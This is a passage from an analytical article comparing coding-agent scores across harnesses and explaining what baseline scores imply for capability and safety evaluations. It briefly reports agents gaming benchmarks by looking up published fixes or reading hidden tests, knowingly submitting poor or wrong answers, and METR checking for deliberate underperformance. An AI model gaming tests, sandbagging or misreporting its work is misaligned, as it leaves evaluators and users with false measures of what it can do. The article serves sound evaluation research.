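The mini-swe-agent results fit the claim well from GPT-4.1 onwards. GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, and Opus 4 only 0.2 points lower. But the weakest model did slightly better in mini-swe-agent. The Lita-mini results fit less well, since its deficit fell from 29.0 points with GPT-4.1 to 9.4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then grew to 12.6 with Opus 4. "Law" is a strong word for a trend in five models. Some of OpenHands' advantage may come from its prompts rather than its complexity, since Dai and colleagues note that the prompts contain hints for solving SWE-bench tasks.

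The two positions lead to different expectations for the latest frontier models. If the harness has to supply feedback, a bare loop should remain a serious handicap. But a model with a shell can run the tests and read the errors itself, and a strong model may need little more than that.

### Seven models in three harnesses

The most careful test so far is *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, October 2026), which ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. It also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, because a difference between two harnesses means little if two runs in the same harness differ by as much.

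Liu and Han divided the usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest, which human annotators expected to take more than an hour, and the other 447. Agents could reach the model but not the wider internet. In earlier runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those results.

This table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved. Each number is one run.

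| Model | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

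No harness was consistently best. Reruns matter because a gap between harnesses may not repeat. In the first round, the number of tasks HY4-Preview solved differed by up to five between harnesses, but in the second it solved 24 in every harness. Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning them with the same harness, while changing the model altered 26%.

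Four of the models also attempted the larger set.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

Averaged over the four models, the pass rate in Claude Code was 0.2 points higher than in mini-swe-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is strong evidence against a large general advantage for either harness, but it doesn't rule out small advantages for particular models. The two Qwen models scored 1.8 and 1.4 points lower in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Opus 5.5 scored 1.6 and 2.0 points higher.

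Opus 5.5 is an especially useful case because Claude Code is its native harness. Claude Code reached the other companies' models through a compatibility layer, which might have held them back. Even with Opus 5.5, which avoids that problem, the interval for Claude Code's lead over mini-swe-agent runs only from 0.4 to 3.9 points. The lead was not statistically significant after Liu and Han corrected for multiple comparisons.

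The same pattern appeared outside software repair, though with fewer models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted 400 spreadsheet tasks twice in each harness, and the intervals exclude any difference between harnesses above two points. On 150 data-analysis questions, the model's score in Claude Code was the highest of any harness in the first run and the lowest in the second.

### Replies cut off at the token limit

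Two models' scores in OpenCode stand out. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both OpenCode runs but only 21 and 20 in its mini-swe-agent runs, a gap of 14 percentage points on average. On the larger set, that gap was under two points, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code and 9.2 points lower than in mini-swe-agent.

Liu and Han traced much of Qwen's deficit to long replies. OpenCode capped each reply at 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached the cap while still reasoning. OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, so the run ended. This happened in 34 runs on the larger set. Of those runs, 33 failed, and in 32 of the 34 the model had not changed any files. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 runs, but it nearly always prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the cap. In mini-swe-agent, the model never wrote a reply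 long enough to reach the cap.

When Liu and Han excluded every task on which a run hit a limit or was lost to a fault, OpenCode's deficits fell to 3.4 and 4.6 points, which suggests that limits account for about half of the gap. They then raised OpenCode's cap to 131,000 tokens and reran each of 73 affected tasks twice. The model solved 99 of 146 attempts, compared with 86 under the old cap, but the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Giving OpenCode a prompt to continue also had no clear effect, partly because most of the new runs never reached the cap. A longer time limit made almost no difference on the hard tasks.

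A missing feature may also hurt less than it seems to. mini-swe-agent doesn't shorten its history, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 hard runs there ended because the context window was full. But the model solved only three of those 11 tasks in either of the other harnesses, so it would probably have failed most of them anyway.

### Two further tests of pass rates

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the SWE-bench Pro benchmark and ran three open-weight models on all 642 remaining tasks, using mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The table gives the pass rates.

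| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about equally well in every harness, with scores that varied by 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively. Inkling's scores varied by 7.5 points because it did much worse in Pi. Pi has both a shell and structured file tools, so a shortage of tools can't explain this. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also had little room to vary, because both models solved nearly every task. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 in both mini-swe-agent and OpenCode but 41 in Pi, while Inkling solved 29 in mini-swe-agent, 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi.

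Dan and colleagues find that the model explains 2.7% of the variation in individual outcomes and the harness explains 0.3%. Most of the rest comes from differences between tasks and variation between attempts. Applying Zhang and colleagues' measure to the table above gives an average model variance of 16.8 and an average harness variance of 3.7, so by this measure the model matters about 4.6 times as much as the harness.

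That doesn't refute the binding constraint thesis, because Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models and the thesis only covers models of similar ability. Without Inkling, the variances are 0.5 for the model and 0.4 for the harness, so neither choice matters much. The ratio can therefore be large, small or close to one depending on which models a researcher includes, and a high ratio may only mean that the models were nearly equal.

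In February 2026, the evaluation organisation METR compared harnesses using a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR usually runs models in its own harnesses, and critics had suspected that the models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex.

For Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop. It drew many random samples from the results to estimate the uncertainty, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them, nearly a tie. For GPT-5, Codex came out ahead of METR's harness Triframe in 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was significant. But Triframe is not minimal, and is more complex than Codex. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. So only the Opus result compares a minimal harness with a production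 one.

METR mentions several limits, including that it tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for Codex. Its connections to Codex and Claude Code were still rough, and it had to rescore some correct answers that the software had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. To check whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR quadrupled its budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the estimate. METR compared each product with whichever of its own two harnesses had done better with the same model in early measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

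Production harnesses may have gained little over minimal ones because people normally supervise them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, realised that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

### Tokens and cost

Harnesses with similar pass rates can differ greatly in cost. The table gives Liu and Han's average cost per attempt on the 45 hard tasks, in yuan for the first four models and dollars for Opus 5.5. Where there are two numbers, the second is from a rerun.

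| Model | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.56, 0.52 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 2.41, 1.63 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

GLM-5.3-Flash cost about three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode (4.28 versus 1.36 yuan), with no detectable improvement in performance. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode.

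A minimal harness doesn't always use the fewest tokens. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-swe-agent only 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-swe-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and each step made the history longer, so it used the most tokens in mini-swe-agent. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness's effect on token use depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness.

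*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a much larger difference. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three production harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Tokens per solved task include the tokens from failed attempts.

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
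| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Goose's reported token count probably leaves out much of the text that it sends again with every call. By that count, OpenCode uses about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for a similar number of solved tasks. Qwen solved 24 tasks in Goose, so all 50 attempts would have used about 675,000 tokens, or 13,500 each. Attempts averaged 18 turns, which leaves about 750 tokens per turn. That is less than mini-swe-agent's instructions alone, although Goose is an elaborate harness that also loads a list of the project's files. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* lists differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. The difference between OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, 1.4 to 1.8 times, is more plausible.

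### The CORE-Bench case

The best-known example of a production harness doing far better comes from a Princeton team's work on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from scientific papers, given the code and data. The agent has to install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own harness, CORE-Agent.

In December 2025, the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the same model had scored 78% in a Claude Code setup from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had also found grading errors. The team checked the answers by hand, accepted eight that the software had marked wrong, and removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the Claude Code score to 95%. The harness comparison is 42% against 78%, since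 the 95% also reflects the new grading.

Other Claude models showed smaller gaps. Sonnet 4.5 scored 44% in CORE-Agent and 62% in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4 scored 33% and 47%. Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in CORE-Agent. The team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, the simpler harness could score lower because it is too prescriptive, not because it has too few features.

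Most of the gap for Opus 4.5 later disappeared. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected 15 faulty tasks, closed shortcuts in 20 and added 10 new ones, bringing the total to 39. In the table, the native harness is Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.4.

| Model | Native harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
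| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

Opus 4.5 solved three more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.6 solved three fewer. Both gaps could be rerun variation, since Liu and Han saw differences of up to three tasks between reruns on a set of similar size. The reasoning settings also differed, with extended reasoning on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent for both Opus models. GPT-5.4 showed a much larger gap at the same reasoning effort, solving 37 tasks in Codex and 20 in CORE-Agent.

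Nadgir and colleagues found from the records that GPT-5.4 often tried to read the answer from an image of a chart in CORE-Agent (56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex). This worked well after the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when the model had given up on that code. Across all the models and harnesses, agents got the correct answer in 95% of cases when they repaired the original program and 68% when they rewrote it. Agents repaired the program directly in 82% of cases in Codex, but only 49% in CORE-Agent.

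On one task, the harness and the model both contributed to a failure. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder from a different run. Opus 4.6 noticed this, replaced the links and solved the task. GPT-5.4 found the input folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. The broken links were not GPT-5.4's fault, but a capable programmer could have repaired them.

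### Elaborate harnesses for machine learning

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, October 2026) examines how elaborate a harness an agent needs for tasks that last a whole day. It uses MLE-bench, in which agents build machine-learning systems for past competitions on the website Kaggle. A good enough result earns the medal it would have won in the original competition.

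In one study, the model first worked through a chat interface. It received the task and an overview of the data, and wrote a complete program. The harness ran the program and returned any error for the model to fix. In the next setup, the model could read and write files and run commands itself, with the same time limit. This change produced the largest improvement in the study. The chat version already returned error messages, so the gain must have come from something else, such as the freedom to inspect the data and try things out.

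Further additions helped little or not at all. No method of searching through earlier solutions was significantly better than the others. One long session with a few extra tools, called Malena, won medals in 55.7% of attempts on 14 tasks. The rate fell to 33.3% with three agents working in parallel and messaging each other.

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with four published harnesses, using the same hardware and allowing 24 hours per task. With the model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals on 62.5% of 30 tasks, while the best of the other harnesses won medals on 47.1%. None of the four performed significantly better than Malena with any frontier model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a harness called MLEvolve did better than Malena on average, though the uncertainty ranges for their medal rates overlap. This fits Dai and colleagues' claim that weaker models benefit more from built-in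 guidance.

The simple design was expensive here too. Malena keeps everything in a single growing session, and its model calls cost about $12 per task with GLM 5.2, compared with about $2 for one of the other harnesses. The graphics processor cost more than either, at $24 to $85 for 24 hours. The researchers say they may have put more effort into tuning Malena than the other harnesses, although they fixed faults in those and tested different settings.

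### What separates small gaps from large ones

Pass rates tend to be close when the model can run code in both harnesses, knows how to use the tools, and rarely reaches a limit. Most of Liu and Han's configurations met these conditions, with up to 300 steps per task, but Zhang and colleagues allowed only 50. In Zhang and colleagues' records, models in the minimal harness often found a plausible repair but ran out of steps. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash took an average of 80 steps in mini-swe-agent and 55 in OpenCode. With a limit of 50, a harness that needs fewer steps would also have solved more tasks. The difference in step limits probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, though Liu and Han's hard set contains longer tasks than Zhang and colleagues' sample.

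Large gaps also arise when a harness leads a particular model into a bad way of working, as CORE-Agent did with GPT-5.4. Greater ability doesn't reliably prevent this, since GPT-5.4 lost 44 points despite being much stronger than the models in Dai and colleagues' table. A harness that discards a model's reasoning or history can lower even a frontier model's score by dozens of points, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. The Agent Complexity Law is therefore a reasonable guide to extra planning steps, search procedures and teams of agents, which models seem to need less as they get stronger. It applies less well to faults and limits that no model can work around.

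Nearly all of the minimal harnesses give the model a shell or another way to run code, so their good results don't carry over to a file-only harness. The closest evidence is a small experiment by Liu and Han with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. With its normal tools, the model solved 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs. It solved 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, and 34 without the shell. It seems to have made up for the missing shell by thinking more, using about 10,000 reasoning tokens per task instead of 5,000 to 6,000. But even without the shell, it could still edit parts of files, which a file-only agent can't do, and it probably had a search tool as well.

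## What a baseline score does and does not establish

A baseline score measures how one model performs in one harness. People usually want to draw broader conclusions from it, such as what the model can do, which of two models is better, or how quickly models are improving. Some of these conclusions need only a few extra assumptions, but others need evidence that a minimal harness can't provide.

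### Capability as the highest score in a class of harnesses

Let S(m, h, b) be the expected score of model m in harness h under budget b, which covers limits on tokens, steps, time and money. "Expected" means the average over very many reruns, so a measured pass rate is only an estimate of S. A model's capability under that budget is then its highest expected score in any harness from a stated class H:

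C(m, b) = maximum of S(m, h, b) over all h in H.

The class of harnesses needs limits. If it included a harness that stores the answers to the test tasks, every model would have a capability of 100%. A harness that hands the hard steps to a stronger model would also overstate the capability of the model being tested, m. A researcher might therefore admit only harnesses that run m alone and contain nothing written for the test tasks.

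If the minimal harness h₀ belongs to the class, then

S(m, h₀, b) ≤ C(m, b),

because no single score can exceed the maximum. The baseline score is therefore a lower bound on capability, though it can be a very loose one. On tasks that require running a program, a file-only agent scores zero. That is a valid lower bound, but it holds for every model and so gives the researcher no information.

Scores from production harnesses are lower bounds too, since another harness may suit the model better. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference.

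### What can make a baseline score too high

The lower-bound argument fails if something has inflated the measured score. Luck is the simplest case. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks may have an expected score below 40%. The usual approximation gives a one-sided 95% limit of

0.40 − 1.645 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.32,

so the safer claim is that the model's expected score is at least 32%.

Luck inflates a score more when a tester tries many configurations and keeps the best result for each task. METR illustrated this with a hypothetical "composite" agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model under evaluation. METR warns that the composite figure is far too high because it comes from picking the luckiest agent on each task after the results are in.

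Leaked answers are harder to correct for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. If a model saw the published repair in training, its success is weak evidence that it could repair an unfamiliar program. Removing web access prevents agents from looking up the repair, as some did in Liu and Han's discarded runs, but doesn't remove what the model remembers. This may especially affect file-only scores on well-known projects, because a model that remembers a project can name the right file without a search tool and write the known repair without running a test, neither of which a model working from the evidence can do.

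Some models also cheat, for instance by finding the hidden tests and writing code that passes only those. A file-only harness prevents cheating that requires running a program, but the model can still read the tests or a reference solution if the benchmark leaves them where read_file can open them.

If a test accepts wrong solutions, the baseline score may no longer be a lower bound on the model's capability, but a test that rejects correct solutions only makes the bound looser.

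### From "failed here" to "cannot do it"

A low baseline score supports a claim of inability only if no harness in the class would do much better, meaning that C(m, b) − S(m, h₀, b) is small. Past gaps give some idea of how large a difference would have to be ruled out. Starace cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

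The premise is more plausible for some tasks than for others. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has a certain skill or lacks it. A model with the skill would pass the test 90% of the time in a good harness but only 20% of the time in a file-only one, and a model without it would never pass. If the model fails once in the good harness, the probability that it has the skill falls from 50% to

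(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

If it fails once in the file-only harness, the probability falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

The second failure is weak evidence because a skilled model would usually have failed as well.

A score from only a few attempts is also uncertain, even within one harness. A model that fails a task three times out of three could still have a success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate fails three times in a row about 5% of the time. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the upper limit is 14%.

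METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from late 2025, shows what evidence for the premise can look like. METR wanted to know whether it was badly underestimating the model, and made several checks:

- **Other harnesses.** Preliminary tests with Codex and with a simple harness that used compaction gave worse results than METR's own harness. In Codex, the estimated time horizon was below an hour.
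- **A larger budget.** METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.
- **Failed runs.** Reviewers read many of the failures of an earlier version of the model and found some tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- **Cheating.** Counting the model's cheating as success instead of failure gave 3 hours 50 minutes.
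- **Deliberate underperformance.** METR found no sign of it in the model's reasoning, though it called its evidence weak.
- **The developer's knowledge.** OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

These checks have weaknesses. METR could not run the other harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less time improving the harness with compaction. It also accepted OpenAI's statements without verifying them. The Codex result still shows that a developer's own harness doesn't always get the most from its model. METR suspected that its tasks required slightly different ways of working from those Codex suits.

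METR also didn't need an exact estimate. It was asking whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months through further improvements of the usual kind. Its pessimistic projection for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and it considered even 20 hours too little for the dangers it had in mind. A better harness would have changed the conclusion only if it added many hours to the estimate. Weaker evidence can support a claim of inability when a model is further from the level that matters.

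The evaluation also treats its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world performance, because METR has found that agents rarely do as well in practice as in tests. This is compatible with the lower-bound argument. A better harness might raise the benchmark score, but real work might be harder than the benchmark because of its unclear goals and unexpected obstacles. To predict what an agent will achieve in practice, an evaluator has to estimate both effects.

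### Does a ranking carry over to other harnesses?

Vals AI writes that its bash-only harness "puts the evaluation burden squarely on the model rather than the harness". It also observes that the highest-scoring models are usually skilled at finding and editing code from a shell. The score therefore partly reflects how well a model works through a shell, and another harness might demand less of that skill.

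*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* calls comparisons between models valid when the harness is fixed. That is true for a ranking within the fixed harness. Whether the ranking holds elsewhere depends on the interaction between model and harness, which a simple formula can separate from their general strengths. With the budget held constant,

S(m, h) = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ.

Here μ is the overall mean, αₘ is how far model m's average lies above or below it, and βₕ is the same for harness h. The interaction, γₘₕ, is positive when model m scores higher in harness h than the sum of the other three terms.

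For two models, A and B, in the same harness, the difference is

S(A, h) − S(B, h) = (α_A − α_B) + (γ_Ah − γ_Bh).

Subtracting B's score from A's in the same harness cancels the overall mean and the harness term, but not the interaction between model and harness. If that interaction raises B's score relative to A's by more than A's average lead, B scores higher in that harness.

Ramp, which sells financial software to businesses, tested coding agents in 2026 in both a bash-only harness and their native ones. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the three models that lost the most performance in the bash-only harness and the three that lost the least.

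| Model | Native harness | Bash only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Grok 4.7 beats Muse Wonder by 5.8 points in the native harnesses and loses by 2.4 points with only bash. The overall mean of these two models' four scores is 59.05%. Grok's average is 0.85 points above it and Muse Wonder's 0.85 below. The native scores average 2.45 points above it and the bash-only scores 2.45 below. The remaining interaction is 2.05 points, in Grok's favour in the native harnesses and in Muse Wonder's favour with bash. Grok's lead is therefore

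native: 1.7 + 4.1 = 5.8 points
bash only: 1.7 − 4.1 = −2.4 points.

Grok's lead averages 1.7 points across the two harness conditions (twice 0.85), and the interaction raises or lowers that lead by 4.1 points (twice 2.05), depending on the harness. In the "native" condition each model ran in its own company's harness, so the harness term compares the companies' own products, as a group, with a shared shell.

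These figures come from a vendor's test, and micjm's post doesn't include the number of runs behind them. Even with 500 independent attempts per score, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points, so Muse Wonder's bash-only lead of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. The total swing of 8.2 points would be just under twice its own standard error. It is also one of the largest swings available, because Grok is on the list of biggest losses and Muse Wonder is on the list of smallest.

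GPT-6.1 Terra and Opus 5.5 switch order by a wider margin. Terra leads Opus by 2.6 points in the native harnesses but trails it by 10.6 points with bash. The other 13 of the 15 pairs in the table keep their order, and Fable 5.2 ranks first in both setups.

Fan and colleagues found a clearer reversal in their tool experiment, which used 500 tasks. Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored 2.8 points higher than the largest Nemotron model with the full tools but 24.0 points lower with only bash, largely because it often ended its bash-only runs without editing anything.

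*Harness-Bench* allows a broader check because it ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and software tasks. It gave partial credit for incomplete work. The table shows average scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi-K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 60.0 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 61.7 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 65.1 | 68.3 | 58.9 | 62.4 |
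| OpenCode | 71.0 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 65.1 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 67.0 | 65.9 | 52.7 | 25.9 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 65.2 | 60.9 | 52.2 | 34.3 |

Kimi-K3 beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash in five harnesses and loses to it in Claude Code and Codex. Its score in Claude Code is 7.0 points below what the formula predicts without an interaction, and Qwen3.8-27B's score in Goose is 24.4 points below. A tester who used only Goose would conclude that Gemma is far better than Qwen, but in OpenCode Qwen leads by almost six points.

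Large differences in general strength are more dependable than small ones. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first in six harnesses and second in Nanobot, and Gemma trails the eight strongest models in every harness. Between these extremes, seven models have averages from 65.8 to 67.7, and each of the 21 pairs among them changes order or ties in at least one harness. Many of the reversals may be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once per harness.

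*Harness-Bench* also estimated how much of the interaction between model and harness is useful for choosing a harness. It picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points, although the share of tasks with full credit rose by about 2.6 points. So for average scores, most of the apparent advantage of matching the harness to the model did not carry over to new tasks. Using a single good harness for every model already avoids the severe mismatches.

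There is also evidence that rankings are fairly stable. According to Starace, Ndzomga (2026) examined 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the harness made a model's exact score harder to predict, but the order of the models stayed stable. This is compatible with the reversals above if most of the models differ widely in strength. A baseline lead of 20 points is therefore good evidence of a general lead, unless the losing model's logs show that it struggled with the interface. A lead of two or three points isn't good evidence, even when enough reruns have ruled out chance, because the interaction between model and harness can easily be that large.

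All of these comparisons used harnesses with much more than two file tools. A file-only harness favors models that can guess paths, copy long files exactly and write correct code without testing it. Those skills may matter little once a model has a shell, so a file-only ranking probably predicts rankings on other harnesses less reliably than a bash-only ranking does.

### Rising scores over time

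When new models score higher than old ones in an unchanged minimal harness, the harness can't have caused the improvement. It is tempting to take the whole rise as growth in capability, but the rise has two parts. Call the difference between capability and the baseline score the gap. Then

rise in baseline score = rise in capability − change in gap.

Suppose an old model scores 40% in the minimal harness and 65% in the best one, while its successor scores 65% and 70%. The baseline has risen by 25 points, but capability, as measured in the best harness, has risen by only 5. The other 20 points come from a smaller gap between the two scores, because the new model depends less on the harness. This is real progress for anyone who uses models with few tools, but it is much less valuable to a company that already had an elaborate harness.

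The size of an improvement between models can depend heavily on the harness. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-4.1 by 35.6 points in the terminal-only Lita-mini but by only 19.2 points in the more elaborate OpenHands. The two models come from different companies, so this comparison doesn't show a pure trend over time.

McAteer (2026) argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that this shift is general. Models "keep absorbing the harness into their weights", and engineers then delete the parts that are no longer needed. A model trained on long records of agents planning, searching and checking their work may do these things without software that prompts it to. McAteer also quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer, on the improvement in agents around Christmas 2025. Kaiser found it hard to identify the cause because the harness, the later stages of training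 and the underlying models had all changed at about the same time.

The gap may shrink as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. micjm plotted 13 models from Ramp's test against their scores on a general index of model intelligence. The stronger models tended to lose less in the bash-only harness, but the trend was only borderline significant (p = 0.051) and accounted for 30% of the variation. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index scores, 41 and 42, yet one lost 0.8 points and the other 9.8.

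*Harness-Bench* found that scores tended to vary less between harnesses for models with higher average scores (a rank correlation of −0.76). The pattern was weaker for the full-credit rate, which is the share of tasks a model completed fully. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, this rate still differed by 9.1 points between its best and worst harnesses.

To test the idea, Starace, an independent researcher, preregistered the prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the harness. The study used GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each of three harnesses. The first harness was a simple ReAct loop, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a plan and then carried it out.

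On the easier questions, the results partly fit the prediction. The gap between the best and worst harness was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and between 4 and 13 points for the three flagship models. On the harder questions, the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 points, or 28 when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points either way. The planner designs helped the Claude models on these questions, but the planner-actor-rater design gave the Google and OpenAI models no such advantage. Model family seemed to matter more than strength, and Starace concludes that the gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

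Part of these gaps may come from the tools, since the simple loop had a web browser where the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model to save money. A written plan may help a model more when it can't reason privately first, so the gaps might be smaller under normal settings.

The gap can also grow, and a baseline then understates progress. This could happen if developers train new models more closely for their own harnesses. Ceilings can distort the comparison too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. A better model could still gain 37 points in the Standard harness but at most 1.4 with the Provider Adapter, so measured rates of progress would differ greatly between the two from then on.

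### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Safety evaluators use capability tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before its release. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) warned that flawed tests could lead to under- or overestimates in important risk categories. An overestimate may lead a company to take unnecessary precautions, while an underestimate may lead it to release a dangerous model without the precautions it needs.

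Suppose missing a danger is nine times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution. Precautions are then justified when the probability of danger is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. In the earlier example of a single failed test, the model that failed in the good harness had a 9% chance of having the skill, just under this threshold. The model that failed in the file-only harness had a 44% chance, so the evaluator should still treat it as potentially dangerous.

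A pass in a minimal harness is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a model completes a dangerous task with two simple tools, and the result isn't due to a leak or a faulty test, the evaluator doesn't need a better harness to know that the model can do it. Baseline tests are therefore useful as a quick first check for dangerous capabilities, though they can't show that a model is safe.

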